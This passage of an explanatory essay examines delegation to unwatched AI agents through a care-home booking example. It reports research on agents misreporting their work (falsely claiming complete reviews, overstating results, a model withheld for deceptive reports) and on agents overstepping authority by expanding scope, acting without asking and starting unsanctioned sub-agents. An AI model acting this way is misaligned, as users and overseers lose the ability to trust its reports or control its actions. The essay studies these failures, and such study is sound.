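| Overstepping authority | 15.7% | Scope expansion (7.5%), acting without asking (4.2%), unsanctioned sub-agents (0.6%) |
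| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | Unwarranted confidence (3.6%) |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | (a single category) |
| Meeting the measure but not the goal | 1.9% | (a single category) |

In one case, a user discovered that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

The percentages are shares of complaints, not rates of failure. Agents may misreport their work in far more or far fewer than 10.3% of tasks, because people seldom post about tasks that went well. The communities also lean heavily towards programming. The classifier was nearly always right when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures in the validation sample. The 0.6% for sub-agents is especially hard to interpret, since users may rarely see what sub-agents do.

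Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about ignored instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about time and resources rose. The researchers suggest that agents became better at following instructions, so people gave them longer tasks with more opportunity for waste.

The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. They first asked each participant to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read scenarios for five categories, and every category was familiar to at least one person. Excessive praise or apology was familiar to 13 of the 16 people who rated it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Asking users to recall failures is therefore a poor way to find out what their agents have done wrong.

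Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The categories they rated more severe tended to be the ones they rated harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Several kinds of failure were both severe and hard to notice:

- bypassing security controls
- acting without asking
- starting sub-agents without approval, or giving them too much power
- misreporting what the agent had done

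These impressions come from 14 to 17 people per category, some of whom only imagined the failure. People may also call a failure severe partly because it is hidden.

People who had experienced a failure considered it less serious and easier to notice than did those who only found it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate again. The researchers compare this with the known tendency to give more weight to risks one has only read about. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so a user who never found out that her agent had misreported its work would have answered that this had not happened to her. The experienced users' answers therefore probably make failures seem less worrying than they are, and the Reddit posts also leave out failures that nobody noticed.

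People who had experienced a failure most often proposed changing the instructions as a long-term remedy (36% of their proposals). When an agent had misreported its work, though, people tended to start checking the work themselves. One programmer now looks at the changed files instead of trusting the agent's summary.

The paper also compares users' experience of each failure with the attention it gets from researchers. It identifies 214 influential papers, benchmarks, workshops and similar signs of an established research field, of which only 20 concern agents acting for a user. More familiar failures tended to have less developed research (a rank correlation of −0.46). Of 17 participants, 11 had seen an agent run on without progress, a problem for which researchers have no shared name. Only one of 14 had experienced exposed information, which has a mature research field. The mismatch is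 partly justified, because a rare privacy breach can do far more harm than a wasted hour.

### How accurately agents describe their own work

Comparing agents' reports with their traces can reveal failures that users never notice. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five long reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing program. All the files fitted within each model's context, so the agents could read them all. The researchers leniently counted a file as opened if a single distinctive line of it had reached the agent.

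In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, its report falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unopened files. It disclosed them in only about a fifth. The share of incomplete runs in which the agent misled the user ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The false claims hid missed defects from users. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and the agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that parts of the work remained undone.

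Six of the models also did the jobs with sub-agents either required or forbidden. Sub-agents increased the number of complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, the report failed to disclose it 83 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. This matters for the woman because her agent used four sub-agents.

These jobs were deliberately demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates should not be applied to every task. But screening 60 care homes is much like these jobs in being long, repetitive and easy to cut short without anyone noticing.

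The figure is lower in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It separately classified 339 claims that agents had conceded were wrong after users challenged them, and in 69% of these the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent did merge some changes, pass 225 tests and upload the result, but its report of "Done" was false because it had uploaded to the wrong place. Similarly, a receipt in the woman's report would show that 2,000 euros left her account, but not that the home is holding a room.

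Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same public collection of sessions as Yang, so their results are not fully independent of Yang's. They found that a report referred to about 9% of the agent's actions on average. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. This low coverage isn't alarming in itself, because a report that covered everything would be as long as the trace. But coverage was almost equally low whether or not the programmer later had to change the agent's work, so low coverage doesn't usefully warn the user of problems.

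They also compared reports with the plans that agents had announced. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done. If the woman's agent planned to compare staffing at all 60 homes and stopped after 20, its report might well describe a comparison of all 60. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not claim to know why this happens. They also had a language model count the unsupported claims, but its counts agreed poorly with a human reader's and erred in the agents' favor, so they drew no conclusions from them.

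The test closest to a personal agent's work is in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which used AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps. Agents that explicitly signal when they have finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. The figure ranged from 13% to 89% across models.

The user learns little from such a claim. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks, always reports those successes, and also reports success in 75.8% of its failures. When it reports success, the chance that it succeeded is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.758), or about 84%, compared with the 80% confidence the woman had before she opened the report.

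### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model misreported its work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science that, besides its trouble staying within the scope of a task, the model fell short in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions.

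Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* describes the model as better in other ways, since it wrote better and handled complex jobs on its own. Users would be more tempted to leave such an agent alone, which makes an inaccurate report more dangerous. The press accounts do not give the rate of inaccurate reports, so the model cannot be compared with those that Smyth and colleagues tested. "Deceptive" may also overstate what the tests showed, since an inaccurate account can be unintentional.

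Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to look for the cause, keep the underlying base model, and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. There is reason to doubt how well this will work. Smyth and colleagues recount that when an earlier model, o3, made false claims, OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This may be because the rest of the training rewards reports that look successful, so admitting a gap lowers the score, but Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation.

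### Knowing enough without watching

Even if reports are this unreliable, staying at home to watch probably would not have helped the woman much. Four sub-agents were working in parallel, and the people who used Magentic-UI missed errors even though they could follow the agent's browser live. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites a study by Fernandes and colleagues which found that long reasoning traces can make people perform worse and misjudge how well they did.

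How much a user needs to know about what the agent did depends on what she has to do with the information. A pilot needs to stay aware continuously because he may have to take over at any moment. The woman needs to know only a few facts in the evening, when she decides whether to keep the place: how far the home is from her brother, when the deposit becomes unrecoverable, how many homes the agent never examined, and why it rejected its second choice. She doesn't need the search terms. So a user can in principle know enough without watching the agent, provided that somebody or something selects the right facts and that they are true.

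Selecting them is difficult because what matters depends partly on the user. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* also cites research in which language models making charts settled important design choices that users had left open, and the users did not notice. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether a separate monitoring system can read a trace and identify the consequential decisions that the user should verify, such as deleting data she wanted to keep. The researchers know which decisions to look for because the users objected to them afterwards. A monitor working for the woman would have no such objection to use, though it could compare the choice of home with her condition from March if it had access to it.

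The facts are easier to verify in some cases, because the agent does not write every record itself. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that oversight should rest on reliable records that nobody can modify, rather than on what the agent reports. The user can confirm the 2,000 euros from a payment company's record and the 50 minutes from a map. How thoroughly she should check such claims before acting on them depends on the stakes.

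*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that when the user leaves, supervision moves partly to before the task, when someone sets the limits, and partly to after it, when someone checks the result. It also warns that a summary can hide which action was decisive. The woman's report might present the reservation as the important moment, even though a sub-agent had already determined the outcome at ten in the morning by discarding every home without an online price list.

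If the report had included the driving time, she could have known enough to cancel that night without watching anything. She still would not know whether one of the homes discarded at ten was better.

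## When it is reasonable to act on work one did not see

The woman can confirm the driving time on a map in about a minute. If she had to check everything in the report, the agent would have saved her very little. So if she keeps the place, she will be acting mostly on claims she has not checked.

*Reliance* means acting as though something is true, or will work, without checking it oneself. *Trust* is an attitude towards another party, and a person can have either without the other. A patient may distrust a surgeon but go ahead with the operation because no other surgeon is on duty, and a man may trust his brother completely without letting him rewire the kitchen. Convenience is a reason to want to rely on something, but it is not evidence that the thing is reliable.

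*Justified reliance* is reliance backed by enough evidence that the work is sound, given how bad an error would be and how hard the work is to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that look for security flaws in software, summarises a similar rule from research on automation, that trust should match the aid's actual reliability. A good result does not show that the reliance was justified. The woman would simply have been lucky if she had kept the place without opening the report and her father had loved it there.

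### Hardwig's argument, and a version for agents

The philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He defends such beliefs roughly as follows:

1. A layperson can have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim.
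2. Anyone who has good reason to believe that has good reason to believe the claim too.
3. So a layperson can have good reason to believe a claim whose grounds she cannot assess.

Hardwig argues that deferring to an expert is often more rational than thinking for oneself. Someone who insisted on working out the effects of smoking without experts would probably end up with worse beliefs. The woman's position is slightly different, because she could visit the homes herself if she had several weeks. But *Trust in Science*, a handbook chapter, also counts someone as dependent on another when getting and understanding the evidence would take too much time and effort.

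Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, questions Hardwig's claim that he has no evidence for such beliefs. One can reply that an expert's word is itself evidence, if there is reason to think the expert reliable. A patient can find out whether her doctor has a licence, ask a second doctor, and notice whether the treatment works, all without understanding the disease. A parallel argument for agents has to name the evidence that would do the same job:

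1. The agent has a good record on this kind of task.
2. Its conclusions rest on sources that are independent of one another.
3. A checker other than the agent has examined the work.
4. If the work is wrong, the user will find out in time to do something about it.
5. Together, these facts give her good reason to think that the report is sound.
6. So she can reasonably act on it without checking every claim.

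It can be reasonable to rely on an agent that is not an expert and has no beliefs, just as people rely on thermometers. Strength on one point can also make up for weakness on another. For example, an agent needs very little track record to make a booking that the user can cancel for free.

### Testing the premises

Booking 20 restaurants without a mistake doesn't show that an agent can choose a care home, which is a different kind of task. Even for similar tasks, 20 successes are weak evidence of reliability. An agent that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 20 tasks in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with the same confidence, the user would need about 300 successes in a row. It is also hard to be sure that the tasks succeeded, because agents sometimes misreport their work. If the provider replaces the model, much of the record is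 about software the user no longer uses.

Acting on unseen work is more reasonable when its sources are independent, because forty citations may all trace back to one brochure. The sources can also be incomplete without the agent or its checker being able to tell. In an example from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a search tool listed 20 of 4,772 documents from 1920, and an AI assistant told the user that there were exactly 20. Three AI verifiers rejected this answer when the tool's output included a notice that 4,752 more documents matched. Without such a notice, a verifier that sees only the same output cannot detect the mistake.

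A second AI model can help by checking the agent's work, but it has to judge independently. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false verdict from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's decision, even when the judge can inspect the evidence. The checker should therefore get the report and its sources without the agent's assurance that everything is correct.

A check also has to cover the finished report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three multi-agent research systems. In one of them, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose with the lead agent. Most of these were faulty citations, but about 31% were claims that the lead agent's own material did not support. Components that summarised one document at a time made far fewer mistakes. The tracing was automated and agreed with human annotators about three quarters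 of the time. Someone who checked only the findings of the woman's four sub-agents could miss most of the errors. Checking an early draft is not enough either, because *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that one commercial research agent lost an average of seven supported claims when it revised a report.

**Discovering mistakes.** The woman will discover a wrong monthly fee when the first invoice arrives, but she will probably never learn that one of the rejected homes would have suited her father better. This weakens the case for relying on the agent, because she cannot correct the mistake and it never enters the agent's record. A thousand satisfied families would be weak evidence that the agent chooses well if none of them saw the alternatives.

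As far as the woman knows, her agent has no track record of choosing care homes, and nobody else has checked its work. The argument may justify relying on the agent for the fee, but it does not justify relying on its choice of home.

### Automation bias and complacency

People who could check a machine's work often do not. *Complacency* means watching a system less closely because it usually works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the system did not flag. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes both tendencies to how people divide their attention. On that account, a busy person is especially likely to skip the check.

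A good track record can make people more likely to accept an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and erred more often than a hospital would presumably accept, so these figures do not predict accuracy in practice.

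Two experiments found much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases and West Point cadets in 3.9%. The gap between these results and the mammogram study's is smaller than it looks, because the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, while the radiologists' figures cover only the cases where it was wrong.

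Those three experiments did not test language models reviewing open-ended work, and the evidence from language models is more mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it, so the physicians with access seem to have relied on it too little. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where some physicians received a chatbot's assessment. Researchers could not reliably tell those physicians' notes from the others', so there was no sign of wholesale copying.

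The *International AI Safety Report* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. The same may be true of someone who has been away, because she starts with only the report, and any check means opening another page or making a phone call. The remedies listed in *Trusting the Tool* include having people decide before they see the recommendation. The woman cannot rank 60 homes in advance, but before she opens the report she can write down what would make her reject one.

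### How accurate agent-written reports are

Agents that work from good sources make few claims that those sources contradict. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies, each from a fixed set of official documents, and compared 77,272 claims with those documents. Depending on the agent, 1.2 to 1.8% of the claims contradicted the documents, but 37 to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim.

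The second figure is much higher because a memo makes many claims. If each of *n* claims has the same independent chance *p* of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The agent Codex averaged 63 claims per memo, of which 1.77% were false, so the formula predicts errors in about 68% of its memos. The real figure was 37% because the errors clustered, with about three in each memo that had any. People confirmed 188 of the 200 contradictions they reviewed. However, the results of the audit of supposedly correct claims are still blank in the preprint, so the true error rate could be higher.

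Citations are less reliable. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. With the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked, but the linked page supported the stated facts only 39 to 77% of the time. More searching lowered this figure, from 79% with two tool calls to 17% with 150 for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. An AI judge assigned these scores, which may be too low because the method applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark with citation accuracy of 78 to 94%, and one where the best system reached 65% for citation quality.

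These numbers conflict less with the investment memos than they seem to, because Luo and colleagues counted only direct contradictions, while Onweller and colleagues also counted facts that the cited page did not mention. The woman needs to know which kind of figure she is looking at. If the monthly fee has no source, it may still be right, but she should look it up.

A conclusion can also be too strong even when every citation behind it is accurate. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this *smoothing*. The paper's AI judge found material smoothing in about a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions, about half of Claude Opus 5.5's, and at least 85% of Gemini Deep Research's. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of these findings, so the exact shares are uncertain.

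Part of the cause may be that agents cite pages they have not read. In one set of reports, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited and relied on search results for the rest. When the researchers gave it the full text and told it to match its claims to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 61% to 25%. In the woman's report, sentences like "clearly the best of the 60" deserve the most suspicion.

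### Which claims to check

Suppose her report makes 40 claims, 2 of them are false, and she checks 5 at random. The chance that she misses both false claims is (35 × 34) / (40 × 39), or about 76%, so she finds at least one only 24% of the time. In general, the chance of finding at least one with *k* checks is:

1 − [(40 − *k*)(39 − *k*)] / (40 × 39)

| Claims checked at random | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding both |
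|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 1% |
| 10 | 44% | 6% |
| 20 | 76% | 24% |
| 27 | 90% | 45% |

A 90% chance takes 27 checks, which is most of the report. Five correct claims in a row are therefore only slightly reassuring.

She can do much better by choosing what to check. Her decision depends on perhaps four claims: the driving time, the fee, whether a room is free, and the last date for a refund. If she checks those four properly, she will catch any error among them. Five random checks would include the driving time only one time in eight, and might instead cover facts that don't affect her decision, such as the number of rooms in the home.

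A check is worth making if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance that it changes the user's decision. If there is a 5% chance that the driving time is wrong, and the error would cost her 2,000 euros, looking it up is worth 100 euros. The number of rooms is not worth checking if no answer would change her mind.

This method works only if the report contains the claims that matter. If it omits the driving time, checking its claims one by one will not reveal the problem, so she should start from her own conditions. A home that a sub-agent discarded is harder to catch, because it may have left no claim to check. She would do better to spend the evening looking up the homes nearest her brother than sampling the rejected homes at random. If 3 of the 59 rejected homes were better and she picked 5 at random, she would have only a 24% chance of seeing any of the three.

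Random checks are still useful to someone who uses an agent regularly. If she checked two random claims from each report, she would learn over time how often the agent is wrong, which would give her some of the track record she needs to justify relying on it. Checking only the decisive claims could not show her this, because they may be easier or harder to get right than the rest.

### Code that worked and research that did not

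Programmers already act on a lot of work that nobody has read closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to the code) as in early 2025. The paper's more cautious estimate attributes an increase of roughly 1.5 times to the AI tools.

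The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. No sudden drop in quality followed. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and the share that the company accepted stayed "essentially flat", in the paper's words, although it drifted from 91% to 85%.

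This evidence supports relying on unseen work, but not very strongly. A high acceptance rate means little once reviewers have become more lenient, and counting reversals misses faults that surface a year later. The decline in attention also extends beyond one company. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted open-source changes that people made with AI received no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines, even on code with no sign of AI use.

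*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for research agents. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The people who wrote those papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering without help, but they dropped their best ideas after weak tests and drew broad conclusions from small datasets.

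Separate AI reviewers had pointed out many of these faults. The agents' own reviewing sub-agent never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, but both agents cited the most lenient outside reviewing tool in their final reports. An independent check is much less useful if the user learns its verdict only from the agent that did the work. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their experiments, so research can be poor even when it is reported honestly.

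Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. However, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The premises above readily explain the difference from the software company. Code comes with automated tests, a history that lets programmers undo changes, and users who complain when something breaks, while an open research question has none of these. Collecting the fees of 60 homes is more like programming, and deciding which home is best for one man is more like research.

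### Managers who sign what they did not read

Managers often sign off on work they did not see. A finance director signs accounts without adding up the columns, and a minister signs letters she has barely read. If that is reasonable, it may seem unfair to expect a user to check more before acting on an AI agent's two-page report.

Managers can reasonably sign off on work they have not seen when they know their staff's record, a second person has checked the work, auditors take samples, and customers complain about mistakes. A user can arrange similar safeguards for an agent. Without any of them, signing is just a habit, and the signature does not show that the signer knew what she was approving, which can matter in law when someone approves an act after the fact.

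Managers who act on work they did not see usually rely on averages. A company that approves 500 invoices a month can survive five bad ones, so a 1% error rate may be acceptable. A woman choosing a home for her father makes only one choice, and if it is a bad one, he has to live there and she has no good choices to offset it.

For checking work, four sub-agents running on one model are a poor substitute for four colleagues, because copies of a model are more likely to make the same mistakes. If two people each miss a certain kind of error 10% of the time, independently, both will miss it only 1% of the time. If two copies of a model also miss it 10% of the time, but in exactly the same cases, both will miss it 10% of the time.

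Managers also learn to tell when their staff are struggling. A junior employee who can't handle a task may hesitate, ask odd questions or hand the work in late, while an agent can write just as fluently about a home whose website it never opened. A human assistant who has worked for the family for years would know about the brother without being reminded, and could lose his job if he did the work badly.

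The comparison with managers therefore works best when an agent makes hundreds of small, similar purchases that its user can return. The woman is more like a manager whose new assistant has signed a lease on his first day, and most managers would read that lease.

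## Telling one's own thinking from the agent's work

Even a manager who reads the lease may forget, a month later, which reasons for signing it were her own and which were the assistant's. The woman has to give her reasons the same night, when her brother calls to ask why she picked this home.

People who call an idea "mine" may mean that they *originated* it, found the *wording* for it, *endorsed* it after thinking it over, or received the *credit* for it. In a government speech, an economist may have the idea, a speechwriter may word it, a minister may accept it after weighing the objections, and the prime minister may get the credit.

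### How the agent's reason becomes hers

Suppose the agent's report recommends the care home because its nurses stay for years, and adds that old people settle better among familiar faces. The woman had never thought about staff turnover, so both the idea and the wording are the agent's.

The point convinces her as soon as she reads it. When her brother calls, she tells him that the nurses there hardly ever leave, and reminds him how long their father took to get used to a new dentist. The dentist example and the wording are hers, but the idea is the agent's. Her brother tells his wife how carefully his sister has thought about it. A week later she tells a friend that staff turnover was the first thing she looked at. She did not look at anything, but she may sincerely believe that she did.

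She also has not fully endorsed the choice, because she agreed with the point about the nurses but never asked whether it was worth a 50-minute drive for her brother.

### How people work out where a thought came from

*Source memory* is memory of where an idea or text came from, whereas *item memory* is only memory of having come across it. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main psychological account of source memory, the *source monitoring framework*. Under this framework, people infer where a memory came from using its qualities, such as sights and sounds, time and place, feelings, and traces of the mental effort of producing the idea or text.

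People remember many details of an argument with a doctor in a hospital corridor, but very few of reading a sentence in a two-page report. When they have little detail to show where a thought came from, they go by how familiar it is, or by its *fluency*, meaning how easily it comes to mind. They tend to mistake that ease for a sign that they produced the thought themselves. Language models write very fluent text, so readers can easily mistake the models' ideas for their own.

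People are more likely to mistake somebody else's idea for their own if they have improved it. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises an experiment by Stark and colleagues in which people either imagined other people's ideas or improved them. Those who had improved an idea were more likely to claim it later as their own, even when they were explicitly asked where each idea came from. Imagining an idea did not have this effect. By adding the dentist, the woman did something close to improving the agent's idea.

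### The AI Memory Gap

Zindulka and colleagues tested this kind of confusion by asking 184 people in the United States and Britain to suggest solutions to eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each person produced five ideas per problem, each in one to three keywords, and then wrote a sentence about every idea. They used a chatbot running GPT-4.1-mini for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When using it for ideas, they had to paste in its text and could only delete parts of it, so the words came from the AI.

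About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. The keywords were not on the screen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the study would test their memory.

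Participants correctly named the source of 65.8% of the ideas and 72.8% of the sentences overall. A statistical model gave these estimates for each combination:

| Idea from | Sentence from | Idea's source correct | Sentence's source correct | Confidence about the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
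| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

The paper's headline figures are much larger than the drops in the table because they describe changes in *odds*, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For all-human work, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 92.4 / 7.6, or about 12.2. When the AI had the idea and the person wrote the sentence, they were 37.7 / 62.3, or about 0.61. The odds fell by 95%, while accuracy fell by 55 percentage points. When the AI wrote a sentence about the person's idea, the odds fell by 86% and accuracy by 28 points. The difference can be even greater when accuracy stays high. For sentences that people wrote about the AI's ideas, the odds of naming the sentence's source correctly fell by 65%, while accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 79.0%.

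When people had written the sentence about an AI's idea themselves, they took the idea for their own more often than not. They correctly credited it to the AI only 37.7% of the time, while guessing at random would have given 50%.

One likely reason is that they could see only the sentence. Someone who assumed that whoever wrote the sentence also had the idea would be right when both came from the same source and wrong otherwise. The results tend to fit this pattern, so the 79.3% for all-AI work may be due more to this shortcut than to good memory. This possibility weakens the researchers' advice to use AI either for a whole piece of work or for none of it. The mistake is still realistic, though, because people in ordinary life also usually meet an old idea again in their own later words.

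Participants also overestimated how well they had done. On average, their estimates were 1.12 times their real scores for ideas and 1.06 times for sentences, so a person who got 60% of the ideas right would have guessed about 67%. In the mixed conditions, they were about as confident about ideas when they were wrong as when they were right. The woman's certainty that she thought of the nurses herself would therefore be poor evidence that she did.

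The task probably made confusion more likely than it would be for a daughter whose agent searched for her father's care home, because participants produced 40 ideas in about 75 minutes and had no stake in any of them. The daughter is unlikely to forget that the agent did the search, but she may well forget where one of the reasons came from.

### If the user was away

The participants sat with the chatbot and decided what went into every answer, so applying the results to a user who was out hiking is an inference. Zindulka and colleagues expect memory to be even worse when an AI makes decisions by itself, which is probably true of individual reasons but not of the search as a whole.

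Being away should help the woman recognize that the agent did the search, since she remembers a hillside and has no memory of comparing homes. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* describes *observation inflation*, in which people who only watched someone perform an action later claim to have performed it. If this extends to watching software, a user who had followed the agent's browser all afternoon might be more likely to remember the search as her own work.

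Being away probably makes it harder to tell whether a particular reason was one's own or the agent's. Someone who talks to a chatbot may remember asking a question and being surprised by the answer. The woman received all the reasons at once, in one style, with nothing to connect any of them to a particular moment. Once she retells one in her own words, she is in the same position as the participants who wrote sentences about the AI's ideas.

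Some users already describe work an agent did while they were away as something they did themselves. In *How to Clone Yourself*, Nate (2026) recalls going for a run while ChatGPT's research tool investigated a possible funder for his non-profit, and writes that he was "simultaneously conducting in-depth research". He knows the software did the research, so this is a way of speaking and not a failure of memory. But he also says that agents now do the interpreting and prioritising he would once have called his own contribution. When someone describes that work in the first person, listeners have no reason to ask who did it.

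### Feeling that a text is one's own

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) defines *psychological ownership* as the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. A person can feel this about a text she knows software wrote, or claim the text as her own without feeling it.

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants. People did not consider themselves the owners or authors of text an AI had generated for them, but they did not publicly name the AI as its author. Making the text more personal did not change this. Having more influence over the text increased their sense of ownership, and longer prompts can also help, according to the title of *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024).

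*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites work by Wasi and colleagues in which people felt more ownership of AI-generated emails than of AI-generated poems, and would claim authorship of texts they did not feel they owned. The woman typed one short request, so her agent's report may not feel like hers, but she may still take credit for it on the phone.

Asking people to reflect when they use AI may reduce *self-serving attribution*, the tendency to credit one's own ability for successes and blame something else for failures. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who used ChatGPT freely scored 0.42 on an index of this tendency, while those whose use included reflection scored 0.21. The difference is moderate, but reflection takes little effort.

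### Opinions that move towards the AI's

An AI can also change what a person sincerely thinks. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant was biased for or against social media were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant.

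*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two later experiments with 2,582 participants in total. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote alone, some received suggestions that favoured testing as they typed, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The suggestions moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did, and opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions.

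In the other experiment, the researchers had recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. Opinions on the death penalty, fracking and two other topics again shifted towards the AI's position. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

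Warnings may work better for other tasks. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns of light and dark cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. In a later phase, people who had been warned misclassified 15% of the patterns of that type, compared with 24% for people who had not. Unlike opinions about the death penalty, though, these patterns have a correct answer that people can see.

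Reading a finished report is more like reading the list than like accepting suggestions while typing, so its influence on the woman may be weaker. The experiments also measured opinions only shortly after people wrote. But one explanation the researchers consider is that people infer their views from what they have written. If so, defending the home to her brother could make the woman believe in it more strongly.

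### Could the agent be part of her mind?

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, makes the best-known argument that a tool a person relies on heavily can be part of her mind. Someone might therefore object that there is no boundary between a person's own thinking and the agent's work. The paper's example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address.

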